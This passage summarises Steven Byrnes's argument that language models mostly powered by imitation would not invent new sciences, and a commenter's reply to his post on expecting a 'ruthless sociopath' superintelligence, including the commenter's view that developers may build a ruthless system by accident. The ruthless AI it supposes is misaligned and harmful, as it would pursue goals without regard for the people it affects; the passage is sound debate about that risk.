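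Byrnes does not expect imitation to be enough for superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks that, at least in their present form, they would not develop new sciences and technologies as humanity did. A language model can imitate somebody who has just spent a month studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but he doubts that it can learn from examples how to learn an entirely new subject. The models would need some way to choose which new ideas to keep, and he argues that only the ideas' consequences could serve as a lasting test. The influence of the original human data would fade over the centuries.

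A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* objected that developers were giving language models more and more reinforcement learning, so evidence that most of their ability comes from imitation might soon be out of date. The commenter also thought an optimist could reply that a system built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it learned to pursue them more effectively. People invent things by considering consequences, but their social instincts keep them from being ruthless, and a model that had absorbed similar instincts from text might do the same. The commenter expected developers to produce a ruthless system by accident unless they were very skilled or very lucky, but did not think Byrnes had answered the best version of the optimistic case. In July 2026, Byrnes defended his premise again in a post titled *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning,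 not RL*.
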